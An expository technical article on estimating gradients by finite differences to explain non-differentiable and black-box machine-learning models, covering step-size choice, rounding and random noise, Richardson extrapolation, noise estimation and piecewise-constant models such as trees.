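# Finite-difference gradient estimates for explaining non-differentiable and black-box models

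## Gradients as explanations, and models that have none

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. For example, if a model predicts the probability that a loan applicant will default, an attribution method gives each input feature (income, age, existing debt) a number that measures how much it mattered to that prediction. Many of the standard methods compute these numbers from the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the features. Some models have no useful gradient, and others sit behind an interface that returns only outputs. Finite-difference methods work in both situations. They move the input by a chosen amount, query the model again, and divide the change in output by the distance moved.

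Let f be the model, x = (x₁, …, x_d) the input and d the number of features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define an attribution method as any rule that maps an input and a model to d numbers. This definition includes many useless rules, such as one that always returns zeros. Choosing a good rule requires further assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. The argument for using the gradient starts from linear models.

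### What a slope explains

In a linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, raising feature i by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the output by wᵢ, whatever the starting point. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call such coefficients the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect. Each wᵢ is also the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the coefficients together form the model's gradient.

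A nonlinear model has no single set of coefficients, but if it is smooth it has a gradient at every point, and for a small displacement δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

with an error that shrinks like the square of the length of δ. Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *T-Explainer*, rest their argument on this formula. The gradient gives the best linear approximation to f near x, people can read a linear function, and so the gradient can serve as an explanation. It is a list of coefficients that holds good only in the neighbourhood of one input.

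The plain gradient, often called "saliency", is still used. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies it to weather and climate models and points out that forecasters have long computed the same thing with adjoint models, which propagate a forecast's sensitivity back to its initial conditions. Some versions take the absolute value of each partial derivative, so they don't show whether the feature pushes the output up or down.

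A common variant, gradient-times-input, multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It estimates how much a feature contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to that feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar would yield far more in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient-times-input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first accounts for most of the $115,000 total.

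A slope also depends on the units of its feature. Suppose a linear model of blood pressure has a slope of 0.5 per year of age and 0.8 per kilogram of body weight. Judged by the gradient, weight matters more. If weight is recorded in grams, its slope becomes 0.0008 and the slope for age is 625 times larger, although every prediction is the same as before. Gradient-times-input doesn't change with the units. For a person of 70 kg it is 0.8 × 70 = 56, and in grams it is 0.0008 × 70,000 = 56. But it does change with the zero point. A slope of 0.9 per degree Celsius is a slope of 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit, and on a day of 20 °C, or 68 °F, the products are 18 and 34. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses temperature scales to motivate an axiom that neither the units nor the zero point of a feature should affect its attribution. Neither the gradient nor gradient-times-input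 satisfies it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the zero-point problem in image networks, where a constant shift of the input changed the gradient-times-input heat maps but not the plain gradients.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation first, so that slopes are measured per standard deviation. This makes features comparable, but the attribution then depends on the dataset used to compute the standard deviations.

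### Four ways to lack a gradient

The phrase "non-differentiable or black-box model" covers four situations, which differ in whether there is a true gradient to estimate. They are easy to confuse because the same few lines of finite-difference code run without errors in all of them.

The simplest case is a smooth model behind a query interface, such as a logistic regression or a network with smooth activation functions that a company sells as a cloud service. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, note that providers treat parameters and training data as trade secrets, and that computing a gradient directly requires the parameters. The model still has a gradient, so the task is to estimate it from queries, and anyone with the parameters could check whether the estimate is right.

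Models with kinks are nearly as well behaved as smooth ones. A ReLU network chains affine maps with the function max(0, z), which bends at zero. These bends divide the input space into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one, apart from any final softmax that turns scores into probabilities. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that such a network is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and that the usual product of weight matrices equals the true derivative almost everywhere. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) gives a similar guarantee for nearly all functions used in deep learning. Exactly at the bend of a ReLU, any slope from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient, and most software returns 0, according to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in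 a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). The task for these models is therefore still to recover a gradient that exists at almost every input.

A finite-difference estimate can be wrong when its step crosses a kink. An input can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its region, so no step is small enough for every input, and a user without the parameters cannot see where the edges are. Cong and colleagues avoid this problem for piecewise linear classifiers that return class probabilities. Inside one region, the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is a linear function of x, with d weights and one intercept. In principle, d + 1 queries inside the region therefore give d + 1 linear equations, which can be solved for the exact weights. Their method, OpenAPI, uses more equations than unknowns, so that the system will generally have no solution if the points come from different regions.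 They prove that the answer is exact with probability 1. The method recovers the slope of the log-ratio, which is constant across the region, not the slope of the probability, which varies because of the softmax. It also needs precise outputs, since rounding the probabilities to two decimals would make the extra equations inconsistent even inside one region.

The gradient of a piecewise-constant model is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A decision tree is piecewise constant because it returns one value for every input that lands in the same leaf. Random forests and boosted trees are too, because they add up finitely many such trees. So are nearest-neighbour classifiers and any classifier that reports only its chosen label. A user with full access to a forest could compute its gradient perfectly and learn nothing from it. A nonzero finite difference is therefore a substitute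 for the gradient, and its meaning depends on the step size.

Published work does not always distinguish defining a slope from recovering a gradient that the model already has. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) explains an XGBoost classifier that flags malicious circuitry from five features of a logic gate. It raises each feature by 0.01, divides the change in predicted probability by 0.01, and presents the result as an approximation to a partial derivative. If the classifier consists of boosted trees, as XGBoost classifiers usually do, that partial derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a nonzero result means that some tree has a split within 0.01 above the gate's value for that feature. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) is more careful. It scales the step to the spread of each feature, so that the two probe points tend to fall on different sides of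 informative splits, and describes the result as the gradient of a smoothed aggregate of many trees. This is a reasonable definition, but a different step would define a different slope.

Whether a model has a useful gradient depends on the output it returns as much as on the model itself. The same neural network is a smooth function of its input if it returns probabilities, but piecewise constant if it returns only the top label.

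A remaining problem is that some inputs, such as words or the yes-or-no feature "borders the river", can't be changed by a small step. For categorical features, the standard method in statistics is to switch the category and record the change in prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues do this starting from the observation's actual category. The change can't be turned into a slope, because there is no distance between categories to divide it by. Language models split text into tokens and represent each token internally as a vector, called its embedding. With full access to the model, one can differentiate with respect to that vector. *ABLE* (2026) scores each token by the inner product of its embedding with the gradient of an answer's log-probability, using a single forward and backward pass. But the gradient describes movement through embedding space, where almost no point corresponds to a token.

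Without access to a language model's internals, even the gradient with respect to its token embeddings is unavailable. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in a separate embedding space and treats the swap as a stand-in for an infinitesimal step. Because the model's replies are random, the method samples several replies to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then tests whether the two sets differ. Both categories and tokens require a choice of substitute, which plays the same role as the step size for numbers.

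### Baehrens and colleagues, 2010

The use of local gradients to explain arbitrary classifiers goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010). Earlier methods used differences, as Baehrens and colleagues recount. In 2002, Féraud and Clérot varied one input of a neural network over an interval while holding the others fixed, and in 2008, Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared a model's prediction with its prediction when some features were missing. Baehrens and colleagues wanted a method that covered movement in any direction, including weighted combinations of features, and did not require discretizing continuous features.

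"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" defines the "explanation vector" of a classifier that outputs a probability as the gradient of that probability at x. The paper tests this on a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth model with a closed-form gradient, trained to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The data held 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. The paper ranks the substructures by average gradient over the 4,512 test compounds and compares the ranking with the chemical literature. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five substructures known to suppress the effect had a mean rank of 138. Individual gradients also showed an exception that the average would hide. Epoxides raise the predicted risk in most compounds, but in steroids almost all the epoxide gradients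 were slightly negative, and chemists had already established that steroids are immune to that effect.

This is good evidence that gradients of a decent model can track real structure. However, features such as the number of epoxide groups are whole-number counts, so the slope had to approximate the effect of adding one group.

Many classifiers output only a label. For those, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth imitation and differentiated the imitation. The recipe is short:

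1. Use the classifier to label a set of points z₁, …, z_n. The training inputs will do, and further points are free, since the classifier can label them too.
2. Place a Gaussian bump k on every point, and estimate the probability of class c at x as the sum of k(x − zⱼ) over the points labelled c, divided by the sum over all points. This is a Parzen-window estimate.
3. Choose the width of the bumps so that the imitation's labels disagree with the classifier's as seldom as possible.
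4. Take the gradient of the estimated probability at x.

They tried this on Fisher's Iris data, with a nearest-neighbour classifier that separates versicolor from the two other species. The best width was 0.26 in standardized units. The resulting vectors distinguished setosa from versicolor by its smaller petals and virginica by its larger ones. On 16 × 16 images of handwritten twos and eights, the imitation's labels differed from a support vector machine's on 2% of test images, and the vectors showed which strokes to add or erase to turn one digit into the other. They could have differentiated the support vector machine's real-valued decision function, which is often smooth, but they avoided it because with the usual Gaussian kernel the function returns toward zero far from the data, so its slope there can point the wrong way.

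There is less evidence for the imitation than for the direct gradient. The evidence consists of examples on flowers and pictures where the explanations look sensible, with no ranking checked against outside knowledge. The imitation explains only the labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if their internal computations differ.

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that a gradient can be zero even where a feature matters. If three clusters lie in a horizontal row and the middle one has its own class, the probability of that class peaks at the middle cluster's centre. The gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position determines the class. Second derivatives can reveal the relevant axis at that point, but they don't give it a sign. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, second derivatives are zero too, and the only remedy they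 offered was a wider kernel, which captures coarser structure. Later methods for step-like models also give up fine detail to get a nonzero gradient.

### Notation and the price of a query

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| f | the model's output as one number, such as the probability of one class |
| x | the input to explain |
| d | the number of features in x |
| h | step size: the distance by which one feature moves |
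| σ | smoothing width: the standard deviation of random perturbations added to the whole input |
| ε | a bound on the rounding error in the output |
| s | the standard deviation of random error in the output |

The width of a Parzen kernel is similar to σ, but it controls averaging over labelled data points rather than over new random perturbations of x.

With full access, the computation needed for a gradient hardly depends on d. Ancona and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for all features together. Under query access, the natural measure is the number of queries, each of which sends an input and reads the output. Moving each feature once and comparing with the original output takes d + 1 queries, and moving each feature both up and down takes 2d. The hardware classifier has five features, so it needs very few queries. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*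 reports 0.16 milliseconds per explanation, about a seventh of the time taken on the same model by SHAP, a method that averages over subsets of features. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so one explanation takes at least 150,529 queries.

When a model's outputs are random, averaging n replies reduces the random error from s to s/√n but requires n times as many calls. For a 200-token prompt with one replacement per token, sampling 20 replies for the original prompt and each of its 200 variants takes 20 × 201 = 4,020 calls to the language model for a single explanation.

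## Difference quotients and the choice of step size

A difference quotient estimates the slope of f along one feature from two queries. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that x + h·eᵢ is the input with feature i raised by h and everything else unchanged. The standard quotients are

- forward: [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h
- backward: [f(x) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / h
- central: [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

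The central quotient is the average of the other two. Forward quotients give attributions for all d features as follows:

1. Query the model at x and store the answer.
2. For each feature i, copy x, add h to feature i, and query the model at the copy.
3. Subtract the stored f(x) and divide by the distance that the feature moved.

Estimating the gradient with forward quotients takes d + 1 queries if f(x) is stored and reused. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method for Black-Box Constrained Optimization*, count 2d for the same estimator because they query both ends of every difference. Central quotients also need 2d queries, but storing values can't reduce that number because no two features share a query point. For a 224 × 224 colour image, central quotients need about 300,000 queries, twice as many as forward quotients with f(x) stored.

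The distance in the last step is not always exactly h. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so x + h is rounded to a nearby representable number, and an interface that accepts only whole years may turn an age of 40.3 into 40. At the edge of a feature's range, it may be possible to step in only one direction. An applicant with no debt can't have less, so a backward or central quotient would evaluate the model on an impossible applicant.

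### Truncation error

Fix every feature except i and write g(t) = f(x + t·eᵢ), so that the slope to estimate is g′(0). If g has two derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

g(h) = g(0) + g′(0)·h + ½·g″(ξ)·h²

for some ξ between 0 and h. Subtracting g(0) and dividing by h leaves g′(0) plus an error of ½·g″(ξ)·h. If M₂ is an upper bound on |g″| over the interval, the forward quotient is therefore off by at most M₂h/2. Zhou and colleagues prove the same bound without using a second derivative. They assume only that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and L takes the place of M₂.

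For the central quotient, one more term is needed in the expansion:

g(±h) = g(0) ± g′(0)·h + ½·g″(0)·h² ± (1/6)·g‴(ξ±)·h³.

Subtracting g(−h) from g(h) cancels the h² terms, which are the same in both Taylor expansions. After division by 2h, the error is at most M₃h²/6, where M₃ bounds |g‴|. Halving the step halves the error bound for the forward quotient and quarters it for the central quotient. Both quotients are exact for a linear model at any step size, and the central quotient is also exact for a quadratic.

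### Error in the output

With perfect outputs, the smallest possible step would be best. Real outputs carry some error. Suppose each returned value differs from the true f by at most ε. In the worst case one value is too high by ε and the other too low by ε, so the numerator is off by 2ε. This adds 2ε/h to the forward error and 2ε/(2h) = ε/h to the central error. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give the resulting totals:

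- forward: M₂h/2 + 2ε/h
- central: M₃h²/6 + ε/h

In each error bound, one term grows with h and the other shrinks, so the bound is smallest where its derivative is zero. For the forward difference, this gives M₂/2 = 2ε/h², so the best step is h* = 2√(ε/M₂), where the bound equals 2√(M₂ε). For the central difference, it gives M₃h/3 = ε/h², so h* = (3ε/M₃)^(1/3), where the bound equals M₃h*²/2.

With M₂ = M₃ = 1, two kinds of output give very different answers:

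| Output | ε | Forward h* | Forward error bound | Central h* | Central error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Score rounded to two decimals | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In double precision, either quotient is accurate enough for an explanation, so the forward one is sufficient and needs fewer model evaluations. With the rounded score, the forward bound is so wide that when the estimated slope is 0.10, the true slope could be positive or negative. *SAGE* (2025) builds on this kind of bound to compute a region guaranteed to contain the true gradient, rather than a single estimate. For a given noise bound, the region is smallest at a particular sampling radius.

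Values of 1 for M₂ and M₃ are only an illustration. In a logistic model, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with a feature that enters z with weight 1, the second and third derivatives of p are at most about 0.096 and 0.125 in absolute value. With two-decimal rounding, the best step is 0.46 for forward differences and 0.49 for central differences. The error bounds are 0.044 and 0.015, and the steepest possible slope is 0.25. If the feature is measured in standard deviations, the best step is therefore about half a standard deviation. That is a large step for a "local" explanation, but with this rounding a much smaller step would raise the error bound.

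### Library defaults on a rounded score

Numerical libraries usually assume that function values are accurate to full precision. According to Shi and colleagues, the common step size is the square root of machine precision, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in double precision, multiplied by |x| when |x| exceeds 1. They note that this step size is a poor choice when the function values have large errors.

On a rounded score the usual result is zero. Suppose the underlying score is sin(x), whose second and third derivatives never exceed 1, and the interface rounds it to two decimals. At x = 1 the true slope is cos(1) ≈ 0.54. The quotients come out as:

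| Step h | Forward | Central |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

With the default step, the underlying score rises by only 8 × 10⁻⁹. The rounded score changes only if a rounding threshold lies within that interval. Thresholds are 0.01 apart, so for a typical input the chance is about one in a million. When one does lie there, the quotient is 0.01 divided by the step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 670,000. Explanations based on these quotients would almost always assign zero importance to every feature, and very occasionally assign enormous importance to one. The central difference at h = 0.01 is accurate partly by luck, since the error bound at that step is 0.5.

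Rounding inside a computation can have the same effect. In *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, Moré and Wild (2010) compute t² by taking 30 successive square roots of t, squaring 30 times to undo them, and then squaring once more. The result approximates t², with noise that has a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. At t = 2, where the slope of t² is 4, the computed values at the two points separated by the default step are identical, so the estimated slope is 0. A well-chosen step gives an estimate correct to about four digits.

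Many neural networks run in single precision, where the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to a feature with value 1 doesn't change it, so the model receives the same input twice. Even if the only error in the output were a single rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the formulas with M₂ = M₃ = 1 would give steps of about 0.0005 and 0.006.

### Richardson extrapolation

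Two central quotients with different steps can be combined to cancel the leading truncation error. Let D(h) be the central quotient. For a smooth enough function, D(h) = g′(0) + c·h² plus terms of order h⁴, and D(2h) has the same constant c multiplied by 4h². The combination

[4·D(h) − D(2h)] / 3

therefore has no h² term. This is Richardson extrapolation. It costs 4d queries for all features, and its truncation error is at most M₅h⁴/30, where M₅ bounds the fifth derivative.

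The larger weights also amplify output error, from ε/h to 1.5ε/h. With M₅ = 1 and the two-decimal score, the best step is about 0.56 and the error bound is 0.017, compared with 0.03 for a plain central quotient. Doubling the queries roughly halves the bound, but the outer points lie 1.1 units from x on either side. A real model may have sharp features within that distance, and the fifth derivative of an unfamiliar model is hard to guess. Raising the order also brings diminishing returns. By Moré and Wild's general rate, a method with truncation error of order h^p can reach an error of order ε^(p/(p+1)), so the exponent rises from 1/2 for forward quotients to 2/3 for central ones and 4/5 after one extrapolation, but never reaches 1.

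### Random outputs and repeated queries

Some models give a different answer each time, for example because they sample their replies or estimate an average by simulation. Suppose a reply at any input has mean f and standard deviation s, and the user averages n independent replies at each query point. Each average has variance s²/n, and the difference of two independent averages has variance 2s²/n. Dividing by h or 2h divides the variance by h² or 4h². The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so it is at most

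- forward: M₂²h²/4 + 2s²/(nh²)
- central: M₃²h⁴/36 + s²/(2nh²)

Minimizing these bounds over h gives h⁴ = 8s²/(n·M₂²) for forward quotients and h⁶ = 9s²/(n·M₃²) for central ones. The smallest forward bound is then √2·M₂·s/√n, which falls as n^(−1/2), and the smallest central bound is about 0.36·(M₃s²/n)^(2/3), which falls as n^(−2/3). Moré and Wild derive the n = 1 case, with a matching lower bound that uses the smallest size of the second or third derivative on the interval instead of the largest. *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (Li, Lam and Peng, 2026) gives the result for central quotients with general n.

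These rates are slow. With s = 0.1, M₂ = M₃ = 1 and 20 replies per point, the best forward step is 0.25 and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.18. The best central step is 0.41, with an error of 0.05. With 2,000 replies per point, the errors fall to 0.056 and 0.010. Using 100 times as many queries therefore cuts the forward error by a factor of 3.2 and the central error by 4.6, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall by a factor of 10. The improvement is smaller because the best step shrinks as n grows, and a shorter step magnifies the remaining noise. To gain one decimal digit, forward quotients need 10,000 times as many replies and central quotients 1,000 times.

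Moré and Wild tested step sizes on a financial simulation that estimated the present value of a payment three years ahead under random interest rates. Each evaluation averaged a million random draws. Most step sizes gave relative errors above 100%, and the estimate from their chosen step was correct only in its first digit.

All d forward quotients subtract the same estimate of f(x), so with equal steps an error in that estimate shifts every attribution by the same amount. The shift preserves the order of the signed attributions but can flip the signs of small ones. The query at x is therefore worth repeating more often than the others. For a fixed total number of queries, the total variance is smallest with √d times as many repeats at x as at each other point. With 100 features, raising the repeats at x from equal to ten times as many as at each other point increases the total number of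 queries by about 9% and cuts the variance of each attribution by 45%.

### Shared random seeds

If the user can control the model's randomness, evaluating both points in the difference with the same random seed reduces noise with much less computation than repetition, because much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. If the correlation between the two outputs is ρ, the variance of their difference falls from 2s² to 2(1 − ρ)s². Li and colleagues model the technique as multiplying the variance by a constant below 1.

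Using the same random numbers at both points can reduce the error by more than a constant factor. Suppose a model returns (3 + Z)·x, where Z is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 with a step of h = 0.1, independent draws of Z give the forward quotient a variance of 221. With the same Z at both points, the quotient is exactly 3 + Z, so its variance is 1 at any step size. The user can then shrink h until the bias is negligible, and the mean squared error falls as 1/n. *Convergence Rates of Finite Difference Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2015) shows a similar effect in optimization. For a large class of functions, shared random numbers raise the convergence rate of finite-difference methods to n^(−1/2), the best possible for such methods. In *Uncertainty quantification for generalized Langevin dynamics* (2016), a study of simulated particle motion, cutting the error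 tenfold at a step of 0.1 takes about 100 samples with shared random paths and about 10,000 without.

Sharing random draws helps less when a model returns only a label, because the label either changes or stays the same. Suppose a model returns "approve" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below p(x), where p = 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. For a central quotient with h = 0.1, the variance is about 12.5 with independent draws and 1.2 with shared draws. Shared draws therefore need about a tenth as many queries for the same precision, but their variance still grows in proportion to 1/h.

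All of this requires an interface that accepts a seed and reproduces its random choices when the input changes slightly. Without one, the only option is to repeat the evaluations.

### Estimating the noise

The formulas for h require the size of the output error and a bound on a derivative, and a user with only query access usually knows neither. Sometimes the error is easy to determine, as when a score is printed to two decimals and ε = 0.005. In other cases, the user has to estimate it by querying the model.

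*Estimating Computational Noise* (Moré and Wild, 2010) presents ECnoise, an algorithm that builds on an older idea of Richard Hamming's and estimates noise from a table of repeated differences. It queries the function at m + 1 equally spaced points, subtracts each value from the next, then repeatedly does the same to the resulting differences. For a smooth function, the kth differences shrink like the kth power of the spacing, but independent noise doesn't shrink. The second difference, for example, has weights 1, −2 and 1, so noise of standard deviation s gives it a variance of (1 + 4 + 1)s² = 6s². Averaging the squared second differences and dividing by 6 therefore estimates s². For kth differences, the divisor is (2k)!/(k!)².

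One example is cos t + sin t with added noise of standard deviation 0.001, evaluated at seven points 0.01 apart. The first differences give a noise estimate of 0.0067, which is far too high because they still contain the function's slope. The second to sixth differences give estimates between 0.0007 and 0.0009. ECnoise accepts an estimate when the estimates from three successive orders of differences agree to within a factor of 4 and the differences used for the accepted estimate have mixed signs. On a noisy quadratic in ten dimensions, 0.31% of 10,000 estimates were off by more than a factor of 4 with six queries beyond the one at the starting point, and 0.01% were with eight.

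The points used to estimate the noise don't have to lie on a line. In *Estimating Computational Noise on Parametric Curves*, Menickelly (2024) repeated the quadratic experiment with random points in a tiny box around the starting point, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of estimates. This is useful when each model query takes a lot of time or money, because the user can reuse earlier queries close to x to estimate the noise.

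ECnoise can still give a misleading estimate when the few points it samples aren't representative. In one of Moré and Wild's examples, an equation solver stopped after 65 steps for some inputs and 66 for others. The estimated relative noise was 5 × 10⁻⁶ when all the sampled points took 65 steps, 10⁻⁴ when all took 66, and 10⁻³ when the sample contained both. A rounded score is worse, because it returns the same number at closely spaced points. Every difference is then zero, so the estimated noise is zero, and the formula for h* gives a step of zero. Moré and Wild mention a similar function, which should return t but, because of rounding, returns 1 for every t above 1. Its noise level is zero although its error is large.

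### Finding the step

Once the noise has been estimated, the remaining unknown is the curvature. Moré and Wild estimate it by dividing a second difference, |f(t − h) − 2f(t) + f(t + h)|, by h². They accept the result if the second difference is at least 100 times the noise and the three function values are within about 10% of each other, and they try at most two values of h. The procedure failed on 16 of 116 test functions made from large systems of equations, generally the noisiest ones.

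The curvature estimate can be rough, because h* depends only on its square root. Moré and Wild prove that misjudging the ratio of noise to curvature by a factor of 100 reduces accuracy by about one digit. Steps 100 times too long or too short reduced accuracy by about two digits on the 100 functions where their method worked. They also show that the squared error varies less between tries when h is larger, which is a reason to err toward a longer step.

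Shi and colleagues skip the curvature estimate and search for h directly. For forward quotients they compute a testing ratio

r = |f(t + 4h) − 4f(t + h) + 3f(t)| / (8ε).

The weights cancel the constant and the slope, which leaves about 6·f″·h² plus noise in the numerator. The absolute values of the weights add up to 8, so noise alone can't push r above 1. The search multiplies h by 4 if r is below 1.5, where noise dominates, and divides h by 4 if r is above 6, where truncation error dominates. Once it has found one step that is too short and one that is too long, it tries their midpoint and repeats until r is between 1.5 and 6. The formula for r implies that the accepted step is then between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best one.

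On the rounded sine score at x = 1, with ε = 0.005, the search starts at h = 0.082. The three scores there are 0.97, 0.88 and 0.84, which give r = 0.75, so the step is too short. At h = 0.327, r is 15.5, so the step is too long. The midpoint, 0.204, gives r = 5.75, and the search stops. The search uses six queries, two of which also supply the forward quotient, (0.93 − 0.84)/0.204 = 0.44. The true slope is 0.54. The step is good, and the error of 0.10 comes mostly from using a forward quotient on such a coarse score. For central quotients, Shi and colleagues give a similar ratio with four points.

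The search requires the user to supply ε. If ε is too high, the step may be too long, and if it is too low, the search may never finish. On a nearly straight function, r stays small, so h keeps growing until the search reaches its limit of 20 rounds and issues a warning. A huge step on a straight line is good for estimating the slope because it reduces the effect of noise. For an explanation, however, it could move the input far outside the range of realistic data, so a user would want to cap h.

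Li and colleagues handle random outputs with a small pilot study. They measure central differences at two trial steps, δ₁ and δ₂. Apart from noise, half the difference at each step is about f′·δ + (f‴/6)·δ³, so they can eliminate f′ from the two equations and estimate f‴. They estimate s from the spread of the outputs. They then put both estimates into the formula for the best step and use that step for the remaining evaluations. A rough estimate of f‴ is enough because the best central step varies only as the cube root of M₃, so an estimate that is off by a factor of 8 changes the step by a factor of 2. They prove that, as the total number of evaluations grows, the pilot study can use a vanishing share of them and the method can still match the error achievable with the best step known in advance. In their simulation of a queue, none of three fixed steps worked well at every arrival rate,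 while the pilot method came close to the best possible error at all of them.

Choosing a step separately for each feature multiplies the number of queries. At six queries per feature, a model with five features needs only 30, but the image would need about 900,000. *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* (2018) instead estimates curvature once, along a random direction, and uses the result for every coordinate. This is risky for attributions because the step is too long for features along which the model curves sharply and too short for those along which it curves gently, so a ranking mixes reliable slope estimates with unreliable ones. T-Explainer runs its own step search, and methods that move all features at once in random directions use a single width instead of d separate steps.

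### The smooth function under the noise

Every formula above treats the output as a smooth function plus error. The truncation bounds need second or third derivatives, Richardson extrapolation needs a fifth, and Li and colleagues assume five continuous derivatives. ECnoise separates noise from signal only because repeated differences of a smooth function approach zero.

Even ReLU networks don't always satisfy this assumption. The truncation error is zero if the step stays within one linear region, but no finite M₂ exists if it crosses a kink, because the slope changes abruptly there. Suppose the slope is a up to a kink at distance c from x, and b beyond it. A forward quotient with a step h longer than c returns a + (b − a)(1 − c/h), a weighted average of the two slopes. The error can't exceed the change in slope, but it doesn't shrink in proportion to h. It is 90% of the change in slope at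 h = 10c, 50% at h = 2c, and zero only when h is no longer than c.

The method fails at jumps. If a decision tree has a split just beyond x where its output jumps by J, a forward quotient that crosses the split is J/h, which grows without limit as h and the distance to the split shrink together. ECnoise detects no noise inside a leaf. With a small ε, the testing ratio of Shi and colleagues jumps from 0 to far above 6 when a test point crosses the split, so the search converges on the split and never finds an acceptable step.

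A score rounded to two decimals is piecewise constant, like a tree's output, but the formulas still work on it because it stays within 0.005 of a smooth score, whose slope is what the user wants to know. A tree has no underlying smooth score. A user could fit a smooth curve through its steps and treat the difference as noise, but many curves would fit, with different slopes at x.

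## Models whose output changes in jumps

A small example shows what difference quotients return when a model has no smooth score beneath its steps. Let a credit score be

f(x) = 10·floor(x/5),

where x is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars and floor rounds down to a whole number. The score is 80 for incomes from 40 up to 45, jumps to 90 at 45, and gains another 10 points every 5 thousand after that. In the long run it rises by 2 points per thousand dollars.

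### Zero, or a jump divided by h

An applicant who earns 42 would get the same score at 43, so the forward quotient with h = 1 is 0. A step of 3 reaches the jump at 45, where the score rises by 10 points, so the quotient is 10/3 ≈ 3.33. For an applicant who earns 44.9, a step of 0.1 gains the same 10 points, so the quotient is 100. The last two columns of the table describe applicants whose incomes are spread evenly.

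| Step h | Quotient at x = 42 | Quotient at x = 44.9 | Mean over incomes | Standard deviation over incomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The same thing happens in any piecewise-constant model. Suppose the next jump above x is a distance c away and has height J. The forward quotient is 0 when h is less than c, and J/h from h = c until the step reaches another jump. As h shrinks, the quotient therefore goes to 0 at every input. The backward quotient does too, except at an input exactly on a jump, where it equals the height of that jump divided by h and grows without limit. Neither result describes how the score depends on income.

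Larger steps give better estimates here. The number of jumps inside a step of length h differs from h/5 by less than 1, so the quotient is always within 10/h of 2. This holds only if the staircase climbs evenly. If the score levelled off at high incomes, a long step would also average over the change in slope, which is the truncation error found with smooth functions.

The refinements that help with smooth models don't help with this one. Repeating a query adds no information because it returns the same number. Richardson extrapolation can even give a negative slope, though the score never falls as x increases. At x = 42, the central quotient is 0 for h = 2 and 2.5 for h = 4, so the extrapolated slope is (4·0 − 2.5)/3 ≈ −0.83.

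A forest averages many trees, which replaces a few tall jumps with many short ones. Ten copies of the staircase, each shifted by 0.5 from the last, average to a score that rises by 1 point every 0.5 thousand. With h = 0.1, the quotient is 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 100. This is an improvement, but the quotient still approaches 0 as h shrinks.

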